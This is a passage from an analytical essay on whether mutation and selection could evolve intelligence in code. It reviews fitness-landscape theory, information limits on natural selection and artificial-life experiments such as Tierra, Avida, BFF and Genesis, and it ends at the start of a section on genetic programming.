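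Peck and Waxman compare the two extremes of the model for a bacterium with 5 million letters of DNA that starts from a random genome. Without epistasis, selection eventually reaches the best of the 4^5,000,000 possible genomes, changing about three-quarters of the letters. With maximal epistasis, where changing any letter alters the effect of every other, evolution stops after about ln(3*L* − 1) beneficial mutations in a genome of *L* letters. For 5 million letters that is about 17 mutations, which change only one letter in about 300,000.

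The logarithm appears because improvements run out quickly. Each letter can change into three others, so a genome of *L* letters has 3*L* neighbors, and under maximal epistasis their fitnesses are unrelated to its own. When a beneficial mutation takes over, the new genome ranks at random among all the genomes fitter than the old one. On a typical step (the geometric mean), 1/*e*, or about 37%, of those genomes are fitter than the new one. After about ln(3*L*) steps, only around one genome in 3*L* is fitter, so the population has probably run out of improvements. A longer genome adds few steps, and even with three billion letters, evolution would stop after about 23 mutations.

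Real bacteria do much better. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) cites an estimate that *E. coli* populations in Lenski's long-running experiment acquired perhaps as few as 100 beneficial mutations in their first 20,000 generations. Even that is about six times as many as maximal epistasis would allow a genome of this size. The bacteria were also still improving after 50,000 generations, although they started out well adapted and so should have run out of improvements sooner than a random genome.

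Real landscapes therefore lie somewhere between the extremes, but nobody knows exactly where. When Kaznatcheev wrote, the largest landscape anyone had fully measured had six sites, or 64 genomes. Biologists have since measured much larger ones, but these still cover only a tiny fraction of any organism's possible genomes.

### When the way up is too long

Biologists have mostly worried that a population will get stuck on a low fitness peak. Kaznatcheev raised the concern that a population may not reach any peak in a reasonable time.

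An uphill path can be far longer than it needs to be. Take three genes again, and suppose that fitness rises by one at each step of this sequence:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

The path visits all eight genomes, each one mutation from the next, and ends at the only peak. With *n* genes, a path of this kind takes 2^*n* − 1 steps, which is more than a billion for 30 genes. Mathematicians call this construction the Klee–Minty cube. Evolution would probably take a shorter path, because one of the three beneficial mutations available at the start leads directly to the peak.

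On other landscapes, chance does not help. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem about algorithms to show that this is true of some landscapes with one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. An uphill path of at most *n* steps always leads to the peak, but a population that accepts beneficial mutations at random almost certainly misses all the short paths, and takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

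On even harder landscapes, no short path exists. To show how common methods fare on them, Kaznatcheev used a class of problems called PLS, for "polynomial local search". In a PLS problem, a computer can quickly produce a first candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbor or confirm that there is none. The task is to reach a candidate with no better neighbor. Each step is easy, but the search may need far too many steps. The hardest problems in the class are called PLS-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would provide a fast method for every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

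Kaznatcheev proved that finding a peak in the NK model is PLS-complete when *K* is 2 or more. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no efficient algorithm solves PLS-complete problems. If they are right, no process can quickly find a peak on every such landscape, even with sex, large mutations or mechanisms that biologists have yet to discover. Even if they are wrong, every uphill path from certain genomes on some of these landscapes is exponentially long, so a population that starts there and moves only to fitter neighbors cannot reach a peak quickly.

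The pattern of interactions can matter more than their number. *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) considers genes that have two versions each and interact in pairs. If lines drawn between interacting genes form a tree, with no loops, then no uphill path is longer than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps for *n* genes, or 5,151 steps for 101 genes. The paper also constructs networks that have small loops, with each gene interacting with at most three others. Such a network with 101 genes has an uphill path of more than 33 million steps.

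How a search chooses among improvements also affects its speed. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes landscapes where the genes have a hidden order and the best version of each gene depends only on the genes before it. On these landscapes, a search that picks randomly among the beneficial mutations finds the peak quickly, while one that always picks the most beneficial mutation can take exponentially many steps. A programmer who makes selection as greedy as possible could therefore slow the search down.

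These results describe worst-case landscapes, which may be rare in nature. The simplex method, which companies use to plan production and deliveries, takes exponentially long on some specially built problems but is fast on nearly all the problems people give it. Vazquez Alferez observes that local search in general also seems to work well in practice, though there is no full theoretical explanation for this. Some biologists study average landscapes instead, by drawing the contributions in an NK model at random, but Kaznatcheev objects that they have no good evidence for the distributions they draw from.

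Evolution also doesn't have to reach a fitness peak to produce something impressive, since a population still climbing after a billion years may already be very capable. Kaznatcheev suggests that unreachable peaks explain why complexity seems to keep growing. Anyone trying to evolve intelligence needs to know how much a population improves in the time available, which the theorems about reaching peaks don't determine.

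### Valiant's theory of evolvability

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to determine which abilities selection can reliably produce in a reasonable time. He treated an organism as a circuit that responds to its surroundings. He assumed that every situation has an ideal response, and that fitness depends on how often the organism gives it. Selection acts only on this overall score, without any record of which responses were wrong. A family of ideal behaviors is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any member of it, from any starting point, in a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

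Suppose an animal can detect 100 signals and should act only when five particular ones are all present. Valiant proved that selection can find rules of this kind if every combination of signals is equally common. Partly correct rules bring some benefit, so selection can improve them step by step.

Now suppose the animal should act when an *odd number* of signals in some particular set are present. If its circuit watches the wrong set, even by a single signal, it is right exactly half the time. All the wrong sets are therefore equally bad, so selection cannot favor changes that bring the circuit closer to the right one. With 100 signals there are about 10^30 possible sets, and selection can do no better than trying them one by one. But someone who sees a little over a hundred situations, each with the correct response, can work out the set with simple algebra.

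This problem is hopeless for selection but easy for an engineer. Valiant's theory rules out the opposite case, where selection succeeds and no efficient learning method exists, because, as Kaznatcheev explains, evolution in this theory is a restricted form of learning from examples. This gives some support to the argument from problem difficulty, which infers that engineers can do what evolution did. But it helps only if general intelligence is evolvable in Valiant's sense, and assuming that is close to assuming that it was not hard to evolve. The engineer would also need examples of the right responses, which the theory does not supply.

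### How much selection can write into a genome

Even on a smooth fitness landscape, selection takes time to shape a genome. Researchers measure its progress in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking one of the four DNA letters takes two bits.

J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 that the number of "selective deaths" (failures to survive or reproduce) needed to spread a new variant through a population does not depend on how useful the variant is. A larger advantage causes more deaths per generation, but for fewer generations. If each individual has one copy of the gene and one in a thousand starts with the new variant, the total is about 6.9 (ln 1,000) times the population size. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) explains that Motoo Kimura recognized this ratio of deaths to population size as the information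 gained. In this example the information is about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), which is the same quantity as 6.9 in different units.

This suggests a speed limit, because organisms can have only a limited number of offspring. The forum post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive. Selection picks one child in eight, which provides at most three bits of information per generation. In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit for sexual species as well, and thought the usual rate was a small fraction of one bit per generation.

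By contrast, David MacKay calculated that sexual species can gain much more than one bit of information per generation. Without sex, useful mutations in different individuals compete, and a population gains only about one bit per generation. With sex, offspring can inherit both mutations. Suppose a population has 10,000 genes and each individual has the good version of about half of them, in random combinations. The number of good versions then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 50. If only the half of the population with the most good versions reproduces, the parents will have about 40 more good versions than the population average, and so will their children. The gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of genes. The calculation assumes that a good version is good in every combination, so interactions between genes (epistasis) could make the gain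 much smaller.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be by chance. In one generation, it can grow on average by at most

*k* × *N* × *C* bits

Here *N* is the size of the population, and *k* is 1 without sex or 2 if selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how much fitness varies:

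*C* = Σ *x* *w* log₂ *w*

The sum runs over all genomes in the population, where *x* is a genome's share and *w* is its fitness divided by the average fitness. If the fitter half reproduces equally and the other half doesn't reproduce, *C* is 1.

The older limits lack the factor *N* because they describe strong selection. If only the carriers of a new mutation may reproduce, the mutation takes over in one generation, and each bit gained requires one unit of cost. Weak selection can gain much more information per unit, because a new mutation in a population of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over by luck, and a slight advantage can multiply that chance several times. When selection acts weakly on many genes at once, each unit of cost can yield up to *N* bits.

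For example, with Hledík and colleagues' figures of *N* = 10,000, *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. The human genome would take up about 700 megabytes as a computer file. At least 7% of it, or 49 megabytes, is under purifying selection, meaning that changes there usually reduce fitness. That is 392 million bits if every DNA letter counts as two bits. The table shows how long it would take to accumulate that many bits at three rates. The last column covers the six million years since the split from chimpanzees, or about 240,000 generations of 25 years.

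| Bits per generation | Generations needed for 49 megabytes | Most that selection could add since the split from chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mutation without sex) | 392 million | 30 kilobytes |
| 3 (two survivors out of 16) | 131 million | 90 kilobytes |
| 600 (the general limit in this example) | 650,000 | 18 megabytes |

Our ancestors had enough generations for any of these rates, since most of them were small creatures that bred quickly. The choice of rate matters most for the last stage of human evolution. If the older limits were right, everything selection added to our ancestors after the split would fit into a small file, and only part of it would concern the brain. The general limit allows far more, but Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have reached it, because some selection was strong and inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

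Selection also has to preserve useful genes while mutations keep damaging them. According to de Vladar and Barton, a species without sex can maintain about 1/*μ* genes, where *μ* is the mutation rate of each, but free recombination can raise this to as much as 1/*μ*². The forum post originally argued for a tight limit on the meaningful part of the human genome, but its addendum reported that a simulation with sex did not match the argument and that Wei Dai's version of the program gave the 1/*μ*² rule. A programmer can largely avoid this damage by saving unmutated copies of the best candidates.

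### Why 49 megabytes is an unreliable count

Peck and Waxman give the figure of 49 megabytes mainly to show what is wrong with counting sites under selection. Under maximal epistasis, evolution stops after 17 mutations, and any further change to a letter is harmful. By that count, the bacterium would have 10 million bits of information, although selection has never altered more than a few of those letters. A letter can matter to an organism because everything else happens to fit it, even if selection never chose it over the alternatives.

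The count also treats every selected letter as if only one choice would work. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, instead measured how much a sequence varies between related genes. One example is the homeodomain, a stretch of 57 amino acids in proteins that help control development. In rodents, many of its positions vary, so it contains roughly 109 bits of information, which is about 25 of the 57 units it could hold. The DNA that encodes it has 171 letters, so counting two bits for each would give 342 bits, about three times as much. Adami's method adds up the positions separately, which leaves out information in how they depend on each other.

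The count could also be too low. Hledík and colleagues point out that selection may influence a huge number of letters too weakly to detect at any single one. Together, these letters could still contain a lot of information. The true figure could be well above or below either this count or Baum's 80 million bits (10 megabytes).

All these figures are small by the standards of modern software, and the limits on information are unlikely to be the main obstacle to evolving intelligence. If a programmer lets the better half of a sexual population reproduce, the general limit is two bits for each candidate tested, so 49 megabytes would take at least 200 million tests. A real search would need many more, partly because strong selection uses up the variation it depends on. But 200 million is far below 10^30, so if evolving intelligence takes an astronomical number of tests, the fitness landscape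 is a much more likely reason than the limits on information.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

How well mutation and selection search depends on the fitness landscape, so the evolutionary argument cannot assume that they are powerful on every landscape. David Wolpert and William Macready showed this in 1997 with the no-free-lunch theorem. Among search methods that never test the same candidate twice, all perform equally well, including random guessing, when averaged over every possible way of assigning fitness to a finite set of candidates.

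A case with three candidates in a row, each either good or bad, shows why. There are eight possible landscapes. If a search finds that the first candidate is good, four landscapes remain. The second candidate is good in two of those four, and the third is also good in two. The first result therefore gives no reason to test its neighbor, the second candidate, before the third.

The theorem doesn't rule out evolution producing complicated designs without help, though some people think it does. Its average gives equal weight to every landscape, and on nearly all of them the fitness values of neighbors are unrelated, as they are under maximal epistasis. *E. coli* shows that real landscapes can be much easier to search. The theorem also allows one method to be better than another on the problems that people actually have.

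Evolution's success with DNA doesn't by itself show that it would succeed with code. Selection worked on Earth because genomes, in the environments where organisms lived, formed a fitness landscape that it could climb. Anyone who expects selection to work on programs needs a reason to think that programs have a similar one.

### Is code harder to evolve than DNA?

Programs have no single fitness landscape, because the landscape depends on the programming language and the mutations allowed. Changing one character can stop a program from running, but a programmer can instead choose mutations that copy, delete or swap whole instructions, or use a language in which every sequence of instructions runs. The same task can therefore be easy to solve by gradual improvement in one representation and nearly impossible in another.

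In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Eric Schulte and colleagues randomly copied, deleted and swapped pieces of 22 ordinary programs, and checked whether the altered programs still passed their tests. More than 30% of the mutations made no difference to the test results. This held for several programming languages, and for both the code that people write and the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Some of the mutations may have caused faults that the tests missed, although Schulte and colleagues found that better tests made only a small difference. On this measure, software is not much more fragile than DNA, where about a quarter of single-letter changes within a gene leave the protein exactly the same and many others hardly affect how it works.

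Mutations that don't change a trait can still help a search. Srivastava and colleagues describe how genomes with the same trait can form large connected networks, which a population can drift across without losing fitness. Each genome in the network has different neighbors, so drifting brings new traits within reach of a single mutation and can free a population that would otherwise be stuck. Small logic circuits, a simple kind of program, also form such networks. But very few of the possible circuits do anything complicated, so a drifting population seldom finds one that does.

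DNA's more important advantage, which Baum described, is the way genomes are organized. The gene *ey*, for example, in effect means "build an eye here". Once such genes exist, a mutation that changes where or when one is active can move or resize a whole working part. In a passage Palermo quotes, Baum wrote that evolution then "effectively searched over combinations of meaningful macros". Most random changes to a program don't alter a whole working part in this way.

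Software written by people also has reusable parts, because programmers put them there. A programmer could give an evolving population a library of such parts, but this would add human knowledge to the search, just as environments written by language models do. Without the library, the population would have to evolve its own parts, which took billions of years on Earth. Baum expected selection to favor lineages that are good at evolving, because those lineages survive repeated changes in their surroundings. If so, selection for this ability would be weaker in a population of programs whose world never changes.

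Schulte's measurements show how often a finished program still works after a mutation. They do not settle how far programs could evolve, because a search for intelligence starts with programs that do almost nothing and needs mutations that keep adding abilities. No theorem predicts how long such mutations would keep appearing, so researchers have had to let populations of programs evolve and observe the results.

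## Artificial-life experiments and their plateaus

Since around 1990, artificial-life researchers have let programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, mostly to understand evolution rather than to produce useful software. In nearly all of these experiments, complexity stops growing early. This plateau could mean that selection cannot do with code what it did with DNA, or only that the experiment was too small or its simulated world too simple.

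### What would count as continued growth

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms. Researchers disagree on how to define it precisely. Some require only a continual supply of new forms, while others also require complexity to grow without a built-in limit (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*). A program that prints random numbers would satisfy the looser definition because it keeps producing new sequences, even though none builds on an earlier one.

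Measuring open-endedness is also difficult. One common method tracks how long components, such as genes, persist in a population. The researcher has to choose the components in advance, so the method may miss a new kind of component. López-Díaz and colleagues propose a score that is zero if a system settles into one pattern or produces only noise, and that rises when the system keeps moving between several lasting patterns. But they too fixed the set of possible states in advance, so their score cannot detect an evolutionary change that adds new possibilities.

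### Tierra and Avida

The biologist Thomas Ray built a system called Tierra to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared within a short time. Tierra began with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The program's descendants competed for processor time and for space in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote no fitness function, so a program's success depended only on how well it reproduced.

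Programs that Ray had not designed soon evolved. The first were parasites, which reproduced by using other programs' copying code. Hosts that were immune to parasites evolved next, as did hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites.

The programs mostly became shorter. Shorter programs took less time to copy, and extra code was useful only if it helped a program reproduce or exploit its neighbors. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Longer programs also appeared, including one with more than 23,000 instructions, but they soon died out. Ray acknowledged that the results fell far short of the Cambrian explosion.

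In Avida, a later system, self-copying programs can benefit from becoming more complicated, because they get extra processor time for performing logic functions on numbers. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how EQU, the hardest of nine such functions, could evolve. EQU compares two 32-digit binary numbers and marks every position where they agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

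Each population had 3,600 organisms and ran for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The ancestor could copy itself but not perform any logic function. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned processor time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

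No single simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but EQU never evolved when none of the simpler functions earned a reward. The populations in the last row tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure.

In one population, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, but the next mutation in that lineage produced EQU. Reversing the harmful mutation made EQU disappear, so EQU had depended on it. A population can therefore sometimes cross a dip in the fitness landscape.

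Avida plateaus because it rewards only nine functions. Each function multiplies an organism's processor time by between 2 and 32, and an organism that performs all nine gets about 34 million times as much as one that performs none. After that, it can only become more efficient. Fortuna (2022), in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, defines an organism's traits as the set of functions it performs, and nine functions allow only 2^9, or 512, such sets. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, organisms performed all nine functions from the 306th of 344 mutational steps onward.

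### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski both began with a program that could already copy itself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with random code in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language called BFF that has only ten instructions. Bytes that don't encode an instruction do nothing or serve as data. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then separated the halves. Since the instructions can overwrite any part of the pair, a program can change itself or its partner.

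In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers switched off random mutations, so they concluded that self-copying arose mostly from interactions between programs.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested that conclusion with a tool that detects a replicator as soon as it appears. The team includes two of the original researchers. They compared running the programs on each other with drawing random programs from various mixtures of bytes.

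| Method | Programs tested for each replicator found |
|---|---|
| Drawing all bytes with equal probability | 29 million |
| Running programs on each other | 5 million |
| Drawing bytes in the proportions that running programs write them | 1.7 million |
| Drawing half the bytes from the instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but treating the byte 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. With this mixture, guessing needed about one-fiftieth as many programs as interaction did. Changing one byte in 200 at a time, which is closer to ordinary mutation, was still faster than interaction.

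Knierim and colleagues also stopped programs from building longer and longer pieces from ones they had already copied. Replicators still appeared, but they didn't take over the population. So the first replicators in BFF did not depend on accumulating parts gradually. They are simple enough to arise by chance, provided the bytes are in roughly the right proportions.

Whether replicators emerge depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that in a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, they saw no takeover after billions of executions. The shortest replicators they could write by hand took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in a modified version. When they placed a hand-written replicator in a population of programs in either language, its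 copies often took over quickly. Both languages could therefore support replicators, but random search was too unlikely to find one.

Evolution continued after the takeovers, and on a two-dimensional grid several kinds of replicator competed for space. It is less clear how much more complex they became. The researchers measured complexity by how much better a compression program could shrink the whole population than byte frequencies alone would allow. Random noise scores zero, and a population of identical copies scores high even if the copied string is random. The measure is therefore good at detecting a takeover, but a high score does not show that the replicators can do anything besides copy themselves.

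### Genesis

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, asked whether a population would keep evolving once its members no longer received fitness scores. Organisms with longer genomes use more energy, and organisms die if they exceed fixed resource limits. The program then compares the survivors on energy efficiency, success at obtaining resources and stability in their interactions. It keeps those that no other organism beats overall, without combining the three measures into one score.

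In the first experiment, Sharma ran 12 populations of 512 organisms for 10,000 generations each, gradually removing external fitness. A run counted as active if typically at least a tenth of the changes to genomes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs met this standard, significantly more than with four other search methods, including random search. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 30% to 80%.

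Complexity stopped growing in all seven. Sharma measured it by how hard it was to compress a description of the organisms' traits, and the score leveled off between 140 and 155 every time.

Even the activity depended on controls outside the population. One mechanism loosened or tightened the survival rules to keep 70 to 90% of organisms viable. Another cut back dominant lineages and, when novelty fell too low, restored older genomes from an archive. Without either one, more than 90% of runs failed. Genesis has no single fitness score, but Sharma still chose what organisms compete on and built in protection against stagnation.

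The second experiment tested whether organisms could get past the ceiling by changing their surroundings, as cyanobacteria did on Earth when they added oxygen to the air through photosynthesis. Organisms gained the ability to release a long-lasting chemical, which accumulated in the environment in ten runs. In ten control runs, organisms used the same amount of energy but the chemical never appeared. Each run lasted 50,000 generations.

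| Average over ten runs | Real chemical | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical in the environment | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Complexity of the organisms' actions | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Complexity of the organisms' traits | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The control would have ruled out the energy cost as an explanation for a difference, but no difference appeared. Sharma concludes that changing the environment is not enough to get past the plateau. This goes somewhat beyond the result, because a score of zero is far below a ceiling of 140 to 155. The organisms never began to use the chemical, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if they had.

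Sharma then added protection for new species, so that unusual organisms had time to improve before they competed with the whole population. After 500 generations, the real and control runs differed in genome size and number of species. The experiment used only two random seeds, so the difference is not yet a finding, but it does justify a larger experiment.

Sharma suspects that the plateau occurs because the rules of the simulated world never change. The next version will let worlds with different rules reproduce according to how much complexity they sustain, which brings back a fitness function at the level of worlds. A simpler possible explanation is the penalty for long genomes, which rises with the 1.5th power of length, so doubling a genome's length multiplies its penalty by 2.8. Unless longer genomes bring correspondingly larger benefits, selection will stop genomes from growing under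 any other rules too.

### Systems reported to keep growing

Some recent systems appear to have avoided a plateau. In Hash Chemistry, the organisms are connected patterns of colored cells on a square grid. A hash function scores each pattern by turning it into a fixed but random-looking number. The computer repeatedly picks two cells, compares the patterns they belong to, and copies the higher-scoring pattern over the other. Patterns also occasionally die or mutate. Patterns of any size can compete, so the designers hoped that scores would keep rising as patterns grew larger.

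Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) ran Hash Chemistry for 20,000 steps on grids of different sizes. On grids up to 300 cells wide, the average pattern stayed at two or three cells, but new patterns kept appearing. Whether evolution stopped therefore depends on whether you measure it by the size of patterns or by their novelty.

The rising count is not very impressive, because so many small patterns exist. The standard version has 1,000 cell types, which allow 4 million possible two-cell patterns and 20 billion three-cell patterns. The count could rise for a very long time without any new pattern being more complex than earlier ones.

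In about half or more of the runs on grids at least 320 cells wide, a single pattern grew until it covered about 65% of the grid, which could mean tens of thousands of cells. Large patterns spread because of their size, not their scores. The computer chooses cells at random, so a pattern with more cells takes part in more contests and gets copied more often. On small grids, the edges cut off growing patterns before this advantage became decisive. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges to remove the boundary, runaway growth happened in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids.

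They describe size as a deliberately simple substitute for complexity. A structure can grow to cover most of the grid without becoming more complex or gaining any ability. The growth also stops once the pattern fills its share of the space.

*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports a continuing series of new behaviors in a population of 30 simulated worlds. In each world, several small neural networks compete for territory and learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to change their parameters. An outer program scores the worlds for novelty and visual variety, then replaces the lowest-scoring ones with altered copies of the highest. Moving clusters, scattered colonies and trail-like movement appeared at different stages, the last in round 370.

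The novelty score compares each world with a limited archive of earlier ones. The archive discards its oldest entries, so a behavior can count as new again after its entry is gone. The visual score compares worlds only with others running at the same time. Neither score measures whether later behaviors build on earlier ones. The system is also weak evidence for unguided evolution, because it rewards novelty directly and its networks do not learn by blind variation.

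*TerraLingua* (2026) looks for accumulation more directly. It places 20 language-model agents on a grid where they must find food, can reproduce, and die after at most 100 steps. They can also leave written notes, which later agents can read, revise and combine. In the main version, populations lasted an average of 1,671 steps out of a possible 3,000, and the longest chain of revisions had an average length of 175. Agents wrote resource guides and rules for sharing energy. In one run, they wrote orders to report to a "command hub", followed by manifestos against those orders.

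Most notes contained nothing new, and another language model rated only about 0.4% of them as having medium or high novelty. *TerraLingua* argues that novelty is not enough without accumulation, but its complexity measure, which combines features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, does not require accumulation either. In a version that told agents to be creative, populations died out after about 108 steps, but their notes scored 0.73 for complexity, compared with 0.68 in the main version.

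The agents' personality settings mutated and their notes accumulated, but their abilities did not evolve, because the language model stayed the same. An agent that writes a manifesto is using what the model learned from human writing, so these populations began with the kind of culture that biological evolution took billions of years to produce.

### Bacteria that keep improving

Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, which began in 1988 with 12 populations living on a small supply of glucose, provides a biological comparison. Lenski explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that researchers move 1% of each population to fresh food every day, which allows about 6.7 generations between transfers. The bacteria had gone through 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work in 2020.

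To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with their ancestors in equal numbers and see which increase more over one cycle of growth, as *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes. Wiser and colleagues compared two curves with results from the first 50,000 generations. One approached an upper limit, while the other, a power law, rose ever more slowly but without limit. According to *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, both fit well, but the power law fit much better.

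Growth that follows a power law can look very much like a plateau. Suppose fitness rises by 20% whenever the number of generations increases tenfold. It would rise by 20% between generations 1,000 and 10,000 and by another 20% between 10,000 and 100,000, but the second rise would take ten times as long. Researchers who stopped the experiment at 20,000 generations might easily mistake this slow rise for a plateau. A digital population whose complexity seems to have leveled off could also still be slowly growing more complex.

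Rising fitness also isn't the same as rising complexity. *The stagnation paradox* notes that the evolved bacteria outcompete their ancestors but produce fewer cells when grown alone. One population's ability to feed on citrate is a real innovation, but otherwise, after more than 30 years, they are still bacteria adapted to living in a flask. Judged by growth in complexity, as Sharma judged Genesis, they too would seem to have reached a plateau.

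### Why does growth stop?

The best experimental evidence suggests that poor environments cause the plateaus. In Avida, changing only which functions were rewarded raised the number of successful populations from 0 of 50 to 23 of 50, and new abilities stopped evolving when there were no more rewarded functions left to evolve. POET also stopped finding new problems until its designers enlarged the range of obstacle courses. Chris Adami, one of Avida's developers, said in *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill 2003) that all organisms in Avida had lived in the same niche for almost a decade.

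Other organisms can be an important part of the environment. Horiguchi and Sayama let the result of some contests depend on which two patterns met, so A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A moderate share of such contests greatly increased the number of different patterns. But when every contest worked this way, patterns stayed small. Interactions alone don't guarantee growth, as Tierra's parasites also show.

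Fixed physics is a weaker explanation, at least as Sharma states it. López-Díaz and colleagues observe that the physical and chemical rules of life have hardly changed for about four billion years, while evolution has shown no clear sign of running out of new forms. So unchanging rules alone cannot cause a plateau. The rules of a small simulation might still be too simple. Chemistry lets organisms make shells, poisons, light and nerve signals from the same few elements, whereas an organism in Genesis can do only what its programmer included.

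Poor genetic encoding is harder to judge. Ray thought nearly every mutation in ordinary machine code would break a program, so he gave Tierra's language just 32 instructions and let programs find code by its pattern instead of its exact address. Schulte's later measurements suggest ordinary code is much less fragile than Ray believed. In any case, Tierra's programs survived mutation well enough to evolve for a long time, but did not keep growing.

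A better candidate explanation is that these systems have nothing like the development of an animal's body, which lets a mutation in a gene such as *ey* change a whole organ. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that self-copying programs mostly copy a description, while the host system does the construction. Adami told O'Neill that Avida likewise goes "right from sequence to function". The lack of development may limit how much a single mutation can usefully change, but none of these experiments compared the same organisms with and without development.

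These experiments also haven't really tested whether the problem is too little computation. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU went through almost twice as many genomes and still failed to evolve it, but doubling the search adds very little when there are about 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length. Extra computation could not have helped the populations that already performed all nine functions. It might have helped in Genesis, where nobody knows whether organisms could have done better.

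Finally, some plateaus may be artifacts of how progress is measured. For example, a useful new ability might barely change how well a description of an organism compresses. The opposite mistake, measuring progress that hasn't occurred, seems at least as common. Recent systems have received high scores for untested combinations of cells, forgotten behaviors and elaborate wording.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

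Researchers could start by adding a more complex organism, written by hand or taken from a richer world, to a population whose complexity has plateaued. If the organism's descendants spread, greater complexity is already an advantage in that world, and the search has failed to find it. If they die out, more searching in the same world probably won't help.

The hand-written replicators in SUBLEQ spread, so the obstacle there was finding a replicator through search. By contrast, in Coreworld, an older system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues discuss, simple two-instruction replicators often took over by themselves, but a more complex replicator that researchers added eventually went extinct.

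The next step would be to copy the stalled population many times, change one thing in each group of copies, and leave some copies unchanged as controls.

| Possible cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computation | Many times more organisms and generations | Growth resumes in the same world |
| Poor environment | New resources, rivals and problems | The same organisms start to gain abilities |
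| Overly simple physics | New kinds of action and material | Growth resumes only when organisms can do new things |
| Poor genetic encoding | The same organisms rewritten in another language | Growth resumes with the same world and computation |
| Misleading measures | Organisms with a known new ability | They spread, but the score hardly changes |

Some groups would need several changes at once, because a richer world may be useless without enough computation to explore it. The researchers should also test the evolved organisms on problems that played no part in their evolution, so that a population couldn't pass merely by growing larger or producing more variants.

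### How much can a small system show?

In 2003, an Avida population executed about 10^10 instructions over its whole run. Cotra estimates that the worms alive at any moment perform 10^25 operations per second, so they would match that total in 10^-15 seconds. The 12 Genesis runs in the first experiment together contained about 60 million organisms, counting 512 in every generation. Baum's lowest estimate of the corresponding number for life on Earth is 10^30.

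Small systems can also mislead because behavior may change abruptly with size. In Hash Chemistry, enlarging the grid from 300 to 320 cells on each side increased its area by only 14%, but the share of runs with runaway growth rose from zero to half. Extrapolating from smaller grids would not have predicted this. Life on Earth existed for roughly three billion years before the first neurons, so a measure of nervous system complexity would have stayed at zero for most of life's history.

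DNA has produced human intelligence, but 12 flasks of *E. coli* have shown no sign of it in 73,500 generations. A small experiment would therefore probably show no progress toward intelligence even if its material could eventually produce it, so the lack of progress in such experiments is very weak evidence that intelligence can't evolve in code.

This does not make the plateaus evidence for it. Avida's populations stopped gaining functions because no rewarded functions were left, and a planet-sized Avida with the same nine functions would stop at the same point. Much larger experiments are also feasible now. Even if each Avida instruction takes 100 operations to simulate, the computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for about 5 × 10^14 runs like those of 2003. If a population in a rich world still stopped gaining functions after that much computation, that would be much stronger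 evidence that something essential was missing.

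## Attempts to evolve useful programs

Some researchers, unlike most in artificial life, have tried to evolve useful programs. They choose a task, write a fitness function for it, and let mutation and selection raise the scores, so they don't rely on a simulated world happening to reward the right ability. But they need a score that rises with partial success.

### Genetic programming

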